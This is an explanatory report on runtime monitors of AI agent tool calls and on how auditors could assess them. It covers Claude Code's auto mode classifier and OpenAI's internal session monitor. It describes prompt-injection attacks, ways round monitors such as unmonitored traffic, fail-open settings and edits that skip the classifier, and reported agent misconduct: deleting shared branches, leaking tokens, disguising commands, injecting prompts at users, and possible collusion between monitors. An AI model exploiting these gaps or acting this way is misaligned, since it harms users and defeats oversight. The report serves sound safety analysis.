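# Runtime monitoring and guardrails for AI agent tool use and their place in risk frameworks

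## How runtime monitors of tool use work and what auditors check

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The model produces only text, so to change anything outside the conversation it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as a shell command, a database query or a payment. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model. Companies have given agents tools that delete files, write to customers and move money, so a mistaken or manipulated call can do damage within seconds. A runtime monitor is software that inspects an agent's tool calls while the agent is in use, before or after they run. If the monitor can stop or change a call as well as record it, engineers call it a guardrail.

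Risk managers, customers, auditors and regulators cite the same monitors as evidence that an agent is under control. A monitor's presence alone is weak evidence, so they need to know how many of the agent's calls it checks, how often it lets a harmful one through, and under which conditions it fails. The terms for describing this come partly from computer security and partly from financial auditing, where practitioners have long assessed whether safeguards work.

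### One refund, from request to effect

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. When a customer requests a refund for order 4821, the model calls one function to fetch the order and then another to look up the return policy. As the calls run, a monitor records what they have established: the user has logged in, the order exists, and the return status is "not_shipped". It also tracks one open obligation, that someone must verify receipt of the goods before any refund.

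The model's third call is `issue_refund`, for an amount of 127. The call is well formed, the function exists, and the order number is real. But the refund rule requires the return status "received", so the monitor blocks the call, and the agent instead requests confirmation of the return. This example is an illustration without measurements, but it shows why a monitor often needs the session's history as well as the current call.

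Such a check can go in several places between the model's output and the customer's bank account. The model emits structured text that names a function and its arguments. The agent's framework parses this text and forwards it to the payment service, which transfers the money. The service's reply enters the model's context, and a log of these steps remains in storage after the session ends.

A pre-execution monitor sits between the framework and the payment service. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a monitor handles each call. The monitor suspends the call, computes the state the system would be in if the call ran, and tests that state against the policy. If the policy allows the state, the tool runs and the monitor adopts the new state as current. Otherwise, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent the reason so that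 it can try something else. For order 4821, the projected state would be "refund paid, goods not returned".

A monitor that checks the tool's result runs too late to stop the refund, but it can still protect the next step. It can strip a card number from the payment service's reply before the model reads it, or remove instructions for the agent planted in a customer's message (an attack known as prompt injection). Checking results works quite well for calls that only read data, because much of the possible harm comes from what the model does with the data afterwards.

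Reviewing a session after it ends, as OpenAI does with its own internal agents, lets a monitor use the whole history without keeping a customer waiting. It can also reveal patterns that no single session shows, such as eleven refunds from eleven conversations going to one bank account.

| Position of the monitor | Allow or block | Escalate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refund runs | Decides whether the refund happens | A person decides while the call waits | Attempt, decision and reason |
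| On the payment service's reply | Decides what the model reads and whether the session goes on | A person decides about the next step | Completed refund and reply |
| After the session | Too late for both | A person can try to reverse the refund | Findings about the whole session |

### Why a log does not prevent anything

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes observation events from decision events by whether the software holds the operation. An observation event reports activity while the operation continues, whereas a decision event is sent before the operation and holds it until the monitors have answered. Timestamps do not show which kind a company has, because a monitor may receive notice of a request before it runs and still be unable to stop it if the connecting software only forwards copies. A verdict that arrives after the deadline cannot stop the operation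 either.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to issue a database command that deletes a table called `audit_log`. A logging product can record that command, but only after the agent has attempted it, and if reviewers depend on the deleted table, they have lost part of their evidence. Aegis, the paper's open-source firewall, checks calls before they are executed. It also signs each record and chains it to the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected.

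Detection still has value, but how much depends on whether the action can be reversed. A company can often recover a mistaken refund if somebody notices the same evening, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a customer has read a letter about another customer's medical order.

Holding the call is necessary for prevention and not sufficient. Ferrando states the remaining conditions as a small theorem. Let *L* be the set of safe histories, *u* the effects completed so far and *x* the effect now pending; the monitor has to answer whether *u* followed by *x* is still in *L*. Every history stays safe if four things hold:

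- every effect passes through the checkpoint;
- decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the monitor checks the true history;
- a mandatory check rejects every unsafe continuation;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the call.

The proof is a short induction: the empty history is safe, a blocked call leaves the history unchanged, and a released call extends it safely. The list of conditions is useful because each one breaks easily in practice. A nightly script may pay refunds through a connection that nobody has wrapped. Two refunds checked at the same moment may both pass because each fits within the remaining daily budget, even though together they exceed it. If the monitor crashes or times out, a fail-open system lets the call through and a fail-closed system stops it. Companies with customers waiting have a strong commercial incentive to choose fail-open,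 so this setting is an important part of any description of a monitor.

Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. The blocked refund belongs in the audit history but not in the list of completed payments. A monitor that doesn't distinguish between the two may treat one blocked attempt as a permanent violation and refuse every legitimate refund for the rest of the session.

### Rules, classifiers and people

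A fixed rule compares the call with a condition written in code. It gives the same answer every time, it is fast, and anyone can test it. Aegis matches the text inside each call against 22 patterns in seven categories and then applies the company's policies, for a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. (Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a much larger rule engine.)

Rules can't catch behavior that the people who wrote them didn't model. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent that may reply to a message after reading it, unless the message came from a no-reply address. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and then replies. This doesn't break the rule, because the rule has events for reading and sending but none for leaking. They suggest reversing the default so that the system forbids any unlisted action.

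Rules that check each call separately also miss cumulative amounts. A cap of 200 per refund allows forty refunds of 190. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals and checks each proposed call against them. It blocks calls that would violate explicit limits. When activity breaks no limit but passes a threshold for being unusual, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5 to avoid constant interruptions. The explicit limits still apply, but this softer check looks weak against an agent that is already misbehaving, because the same model reviews its own decision and the threshold rises to more than seven times its initial value after five interruptions.

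A classifier model is a second machine-learning model that reads the proposed call, and perhaps the surrounding conversation, and outputs a judgement. It suits questions that a simple condition can't settle, such as whether a customer's account of a broken lamp is coherent. Barke and Murali call such model-judged conditions "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". A classifier flags some acceptable calls and misses some harmful ones, and hostile text inside the call can alter its judgement. Anthropic uses a classifier in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, and has published the classifier's error rates.

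No classifier can make up for missing inputs. Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with the same inputs can answer both correctly. If the refund monitor receives the amount but not the return status, it must either allow both the honest and the premature refund or refuse both.

Human approval brings in a person who can check details outside the system, such as by telephoning the warehouse. In Aegis, a high-risk call becomes "pending" and the agent stops completely while the software checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. Reviewers have limited attention, however. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring vendor Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring approval for every action in a live system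 makes agents nearly useless during incidents. He describes a pattern in which reads may run automatically, writes may need approval, and the monitor can block destructive actions entirely. He sells monitoring products and gives no figures, but his complaint is believable to anyone who has had to click through many identical warnings.

Whichever mechanism decides, it should record every decision, including the calls it allowed. Without those, nobody can later look for the ones it should have stopped.

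### Miss rate, false alarm rate and three kinds of coverage

The miss rate is the share of harmful calls that a monitor lets through, out of all the harmful calls it checks. If testers submit 40 fraudulent refund requests and the monitor passes 4, the miss rate is 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags or blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%.

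Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks that they had assembled and on 500 harmless calls. It blocked all the attacks and flagged 6 of the harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. The perfect block rate should be read with caution because the suite covers seven categories of known attack, six of which Aegis's patterns target, and Yuan and colleagues concede that the system may miss new variants. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, blocking every one would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

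When harmful calls are rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a week and 5 are harmful. A monitor with a 1.2% false alarm rate will raise about 120 false alarms and at most 5 real ones. A reviewer who finds at least 24 harmless calls for every harmful one will soon start approving calls quickly.

Both rates apply only to calls that reached the monitor and to the kinds of harm tested. Claims about "coverage" are supposed to account for the calls and harms left out, but the word has at least three meanings.

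**Traffic coverage** is the share of an agent's tool calls that the monitor sees. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis offers no defence against calls issued outside the client software it instruments. Suppose the refund agent has such a monitor, with tested detections for every threat on the company's list. If the agent can also use a command line to contact the payment service directly, and makes a fifth of its calls that way, traffic coverage is 80%, even if the miss rate is zero.

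**Threat coverage** is the share of threats on a written list for which the monitor has a tested detection. For example, a second refund monitor might receive every call but enforce only a cap on the amount. The company's list has ten threats, including refunds before return, refunds to a stranger's account and repeated small refunds. If the monitor has a tested detection for only one of the ten, its threat coverage is 10%, even though its traffic coverage is 100%. Threat coverage depends on who wrote the list, and a company can raise it by deleting threats that are hard to detect. It also counts tested detections that work poorly.

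**Framework coverage** is the share of a framework's requirements that a product or organisation claims to address. The company with the one-rule monitor could reach 100% by answering all twenty requirements with items such as a named owner, a logging policy and an incident procedure. That figure doesn't measure detection rates, and the company's monitor would still catch only one threat in ten.

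### What an auditor would test

In auditing, a control is any measure that an organisation relies on to reduce a stated risk. Companies tend to leave that risk vague. An auditor can't test "we monitor the agent" unless the company also says what the monitoring should prevent, such as refunds going out before the goods are back.

*AS 2201* is the standard on internal control over financial reporting from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Although the standard covers company accounts, its distinctions apply to the refund monitor almost unchanged. It divides controls into preventive ones, which aim to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective ones, which aim to find them afterwards. According to the standard, effective systems often combine both.

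It also separates design from operation. A control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when working as intended. For example, a cap of 200 per refund, even if perfectly enforced, does not stop refunds for goods the customer hasn't returned. A control has a deficiency in operation if its design is sound but it does not run as designed. Here the rule on return status is correct, but in a busy December week an engineer switched the monitor to fail-open, and hundreds of calls timed out and went through. Operating effectiveness is the opposite finding, that the control worked as intended over a period.

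The PCAOB ranks the evidence from tests of a control, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance of the control, and says that inquiry alone is never enough. For the refund monitor, an auditor would ask the engineer about it, watch live calls on the dashboard, read the configuration and logs, and finally submit a refund for an unreturned order to see whether the monitor stops it. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's records through the same systems the staff use.

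The standard also requires the auditor to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from the absence of detected errors. A year without a bad refund may mean that the monitor works, or that nobody tried to get one.

Auditors can use a shortcut called benchmarking for fully automated controls. If the controls over program changes are sound and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since its last test, the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. A fixed rule based on return status seems to qualify. A classifier is a poor fit because its supplier may update the model. Even if the classifier stays the same, a new version of the agent may phrase its calls differently from those in the original test.

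Auditors rarely examine every item. PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a class to evaluate the whole class. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample leads to a different conclusion than a full examination would. The auditor therefore first sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations from a control at which the auditor would still rely on it as planned. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and the auditor may accept the result if a sample of 60 items shows no deviations. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. If the sample contains two deviations, the auditor may judge the sampling risk unacceptably high. A true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

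One easy mistake when applying this to agents is to draw the sample from the wrong source. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. A sample of sixty entries from the monitor's log will never include a refund that bypassed the monitor, so a test of whether the monitor covers all traffic has to start from the payment service's ledger and check its entries against the log.

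A clean sample also doesn't show that the monitor has a low miss rate. Sixty ordinary refunds can show that the monitor ran and applied its rule, but if one call in a thousand is harmful, the sample probably contains no harmful calls. To measure the miss rate, auditors need to run the monitor on enough harmful calls created for the test.

The *residual risk* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Auditors can make a rough estimate of the risk left after several layers of control by multiplying the chance that each one fails. Suppose all refunds pass through the monitor, which misses 10% of the harmful ones, and a monthly reconciliation misses half of what is left. Then 5% of harmful refunds survive both. The second factor has to be the failure rate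 on errors that the monitor has already missed. If the reconciliation reads the same faulty return status as the monitor, that rate could be close to 100%, in which case the second layer adds almost nothing. PCAOB presents its version of this model as a planning aid, not as a formula that includes every factor.

### Framework, standard, attestation and law

The documents that call for such evidence differ in how binding they are. A voluntary framework, such as NIST's for AI risk, offers practices that an organisation may adopt in whole or in part, without having to let anyone check. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, sets requirements that an outside body can audit and certify an organisation against. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, gives an independent accountant's opinion on management's assertions about a company's controls. A law, such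 as the EU AI Act, binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise breaches.

A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, though people often speak of "SOC 2 certification". According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, a type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion, the auditor's opinion on both design and operating effectiveness, and the auditor's tests with their results. Only parties who know enough about the system to understand the report may use it. A customer of the refund company who obtains the report can check whether and how the auditor tested the monitor.

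The opinion's reliability also depends on the accountant who gives it. The AICPA, the American professional body that sets the rules for these reports, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor and will act against members found not to have followed professional standards in their audits.

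## Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs on a developer's own computer, where it edits files, runs shell commands and fetches web pages. In its original mode, it asks the developer before changing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of those requests. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

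Developers who wanted fewer permission prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and network addresses it can reach, but somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The other option was to turn the prompts off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode as a middle option, in which a second model reviews risky calls in the developer's place.

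Anthropic designed auto mode around internal incidents. Claude had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted a migration on a production database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour because the agent was trying to finish the task but went further than the user wanted. Its engineers tuned the classifier to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes. They also expect it to block some actions caused by prompt injection or by a model with its own goals, though they had not seen a model act on such goals in practice.

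### From tool result to verdict

Auto mode has one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. The first is a probe on Anthropic's servers that scans tool results, such as web pages, files and command output, before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the content, so the probe alone doesn't block anything.

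When the agent proposes a tool call, the program sorts it into one of three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once, and so do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project directory also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, external services and file operations outside the project.

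Many users had written allow rules broad enough to permit any command, so auto mode suspends those rules while it is on. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Most actions pass in the first two tiers, so the classifier checks only some actions by design. Anthropic does not say what percentage it checks.

In one logged incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete a batch of branches on the remote server. The deletion is a shell command, so under auto mode it would go to the classifier, which in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In stage one, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, stage two gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason step by step before deciding.

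The prompt has the classifier consider block rules first, then exceptions, then whether the user's words authorised this particular action. The default set had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository. Here it should block the deletion because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the user may have meant only local branches.

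The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process.

When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so every task looks authorised to a monitor that relies on the user's words. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier on the delegation itself, which it can refuse. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks the subagent's full history but can only attach a warning to the results.

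### What the classifier is not shown

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. An attacker has to get past the probe and steer the agent into making a call that looks safe and authorised to the classifier, which hasn't seen the planted text.

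When the engineers also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a target or made it up. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier gets the same text in either case and, by Ferrando's result, has to treat both alike. According to Anthropic's documentation, since version 2.1.205 it has by default refused forced deletions whose target appeared only in earlier command output.

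The classifier treats a developer's "don't push" as a prohibition but doesn't store it as a rule. It rereads the conversation at each check, so the prohibition may be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space, which users might not expect. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises writing a deny rule, which is ordinary code.

### The March evaluation

Anthropic tested the pipeline on three sets of calls and reported the results after each stage.

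| Test set | After stage one | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Stage two reviews only the calls that stage one flagged, so it cannot catch harmful calls that stage one missed. It can release flagged calls, which can reduce false alarms but can also let through harmful calls that stage one caught. Adding stage two reduces the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but raises the number of successful exfiltration attempts from 18 to 57 per 1,000.

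The limit of twenty refusals shows why Anthropic accepted this. At 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 235 calls, whereas at 0.4% it would take about 5,000. A monitor that halts honest work several times a day probably wouldn't stay switched on for long. (Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate among calls that the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.)

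In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The engineers tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

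Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It also says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic's later article *How we contain Claude across products* reports the same result as "roughly 83%" of overeager behaviours caught, and notes in a footnote that auto mode is one layer inside a sandbox and does not replace the sandbox.

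### What 52 cases can establish

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases corresponds to 9 misses. (The 6.6% after stage one corresponds to no whole number of cases, since 3 in 52 is 5.8% and 4 in 52 is 7.7%. Averaging over repeated runs might explain it, but Anthropic doesn't say.)

A standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with 9 misses in 52 is the Wilson interval. It contains every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

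|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

The classifier missed 17.3% of the overeager actions in the test, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 such cases to narrow the interval to five points either side. The 1,000 synthetic attempts give a tighter range of 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those cases.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 52 cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss. The engineers also used the set to tune stage one and to choose the classifier's inputs. Classifiers tend to perform better on cases used to tune them than on new ones, so the true rate may be above 17%, although 52 cases are too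 few to tell.

### Comparison with human approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues mainly that human approval had mostly stopped working. Users were by then approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Just under half of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved shell commands, and most of those rules effectively allowed anything.

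A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. That decline is the best evidence for approval fatigue in any of these disclosures.

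Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have done better with far fewer prompts to read, since they blocked more when they were fresh.

The experiment sets a low bar for the classifier because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used, so the 1,053 trials may amount to many fewer separate tests. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March suggests very few, but the company had changed the classifier since then, and its August post gives no new rate.

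Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But people choose their mode, and their choice may depend on how risky the work is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) includes an interview with an engineer at the software company Gusto who said he leaves auto mode whenever he works on production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review work equally well.

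Gusto also found that auto mode refused at least one action in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but it is weak evidence because false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

### Two outside tests and the 720 attempts

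Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot and recommended changes, which Anthropic made. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The gain on unseen attacks is more informative because it shows that the changes did more than patch known examples, whereas the 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the classifier also started at 12% on the unseen set, then catching half of the attacks it had missed and missing 2% of those it had caught would leave it at nearly 8%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

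For the other test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in its comparable mode, let through 5.83% of attempts, though OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the result.

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% at 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. But the ten attempts at each scenario share the same task and planted text, so if the text fails once, it will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case where all ten always have the same outcome, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%.

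When attempts at the same scenario are partly correlated, the effective sample size is *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ. Spreading the same number of attempts over more scenarios would have given a firmer result.

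More importantly, the test provides little evidence about auto mode's miss rate, because the monitor had almost nothing to stop. With permission checks switched off, the attacks' average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks had also been prepared against an older Claude model and not adapted to the models under test.

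### Results that Anthropic did not publish

According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers stress-tested auto mode on 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous, and it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic had identified ambiguous permission as the weakness in March, so a test made only of such cases should produce a miss rate well above 17% and can't serve as an estimate for ordinary work.

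Machine Heart reports that 93 of 253 actions that changed the state of a system (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because the agent achieved them by editing files inside the project. Anthropic allows such edits in its second tier on the assumption that version control makes them safe to review later. That assumption holds for source code but fails if another program acts on the edited file before anyone reviews it. The miss rate describes the whole control if these actions count as misses, but only the classifier if they are left out. This choice, along with the scenarios, may explain much of the gap between 17% and 81%. The researchers also found that false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the stakes were higher.

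In August, Willison (2026) reported that an outside researcher had got harmful code past auto mode. Willison agreed with the researcher that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox.

### What an auditor could take from this

Anthropic has published what the classifier receives, which calls skip it, what it blocks by default and when it hands over to a person. From this, an auditor could conclude that auto mode is a plausible preventive control against actions such as deleting shared infrastructure without a request, but that it does not control edits inside the project.

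These tests do not establish operating effectiveness at a particular company, because none of them took place there. Users can add allow rules, widen the list of trusted services, or switch modes mid-session. An auditor would first need records of which mode each session ran in to determine whether any miss rate was relevant. The auditor would then need to submit harmful calls typical of that company's work in an isolated copy of its systems.

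The tests also go out of date quickly. The documentation lists changes to the default block rules in at least eight versions, and some of these changes loosened the rules. Before version 2.1.203, for example, the classifier blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, while later versions allow routine ones. The PCAOB's benchmarking shortcut requires an unchanged control, so it is unavailable here. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) argues for new tests whenever a monitor changes or the models it watches become riskier. This seems right, though Apollo hopes to sell such tests.

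Auto mode has meanwhile become the default in more products than the evidence covers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is the built-in starting mode for all interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. An October update to Anthropic's August post announced it as the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The update included no new error rates, and the post's data apply only to Claude Code.

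Anthropic ran the March evaluation and the analysis of flagged sessions, paid for the study with testers, worked with Apollo on the pilot and commissioned Trajectory Labs. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Apollo's own account of the pilot contains no miss rates, so an auditor would have to rely on Anthropic for those. Anthropic did publish the 17%, the size of the sample behind it and its failure to fix the cause, none of which helps to sell the product. That makes the figures more believable, but an auditor would still treat them as management's assertions until someone outside the company repeated the tests.

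The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments and said that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company that names auto mode as its only control over such changes is relying on it in place of the human review that Anthropic recommends.

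## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents

OpenAI built a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. It reviews entire sessions after they end, including the agent's reasoning before each step. OpenAI described the system in March 2026, about five months after deploying it. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, decides whether to allow a tool call before the call runs and is not given the agent's reasoning.

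Monitoring OpenAI's internal agents is sensitive because, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, they can access some of the company's systems, inspect the code behind its safeguards and in some cases try to alter those safeguards.

### From finished session to human reviewer

OpenAI's system gives the whole record of an agent's session to a second model, which in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The record contains everything the agent saw, every tool call it made and its chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before it answers or calls a tool. This second model assigns the session a category of behaviour and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspect cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, alerts arrive up to 30 minutes after the session ends.

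OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups that the company was still trying to connect.

In five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which people then reviewed. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan. The monitor found agents that had disguised commands, tried to upload files to the public internet or written prompt injections aimed at their users. OpenAI attributed such behaviour mainly to agents being too eager to finish the task.

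A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. The low number could mean that the agents behave well, that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, or that the monitor isn't very sensitive.

If coverage is counted in sessions, the 0.1% amounts to 20,000 of the 20 million sessions, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. Those sessions aren't a random sample, because an engineer with a custom setup is working outside the standard tooling and possibly outside some of its restrictions.

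Severity depends partly on how the monitor and the reviewers interpret the agent's intent. In one session, after an automated script had asked for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with commands that would delete the user's access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, but some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. A company that accepts the second interpretation should probably rate the session as more severe.

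OpenAI acknowledged that the delay limits the monitor's value. The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so if an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the monitor may not read it until six and a half hours later. The company wants to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they run, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

Another objection was that OpenAI uses its latest model to monitor agents running on the same model, which might not report itself if it were scheming. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system accepted that collusion was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read every session. Using several monitors helps only if they fail on different sessions, and models from one company may share training data and blind spots.

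### Employee reports as a reference set

OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor could detect problems was that it had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as behaviour that nobody had reported.

Calculating a miss rate requires a reference set, a list of harmful sessions compiled without using the monitor. Employee reports are a limited reference set because they contain only what somebody noticed. Suppose the five months contained 200 harmful sessions, 50 obvious and 150 subtle, and employees reported 20 of the obvious ones. If the monitor flagged all 50 obvious sessions and 30 of the subtle ones, it would have caught all 20 reported sessions and 60 that nobody reported, but missed 120 of the 200, a miss rate of 60%. OpenAI's statement would be true of this monitor and also of one that missed nothing.

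Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals two incomplete surveys have both missed, called capture-recapture. If the monitor flags *M* harmful sessions, employees report *E*, and *B* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *M* × *E* / *B*

When the monitor catches every session that employees report, *B* equals *E*, so the estimated total is *M* and the monitor appears to have missed nothing. In the example, the formula gives 80 harmful sessions instead of 200. It fails because it assumes that the monitor and employees find sessions independently, but both tend to find the obvious ones.

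The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. But if one in 50,000 of those sessions contained a missed case, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Planted cases are more practical. OpenAI's staff had already made some deliberate attempts, and counting those that raised no alert would give a miss rate for attacks of that type. When asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, the researcher replied that the agent would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably see it doing so. This is a reasonable argument for expecting the monitor to catch such attacks, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor would catch them. The researcher added that attacking the monitor in tests was now a high priority.

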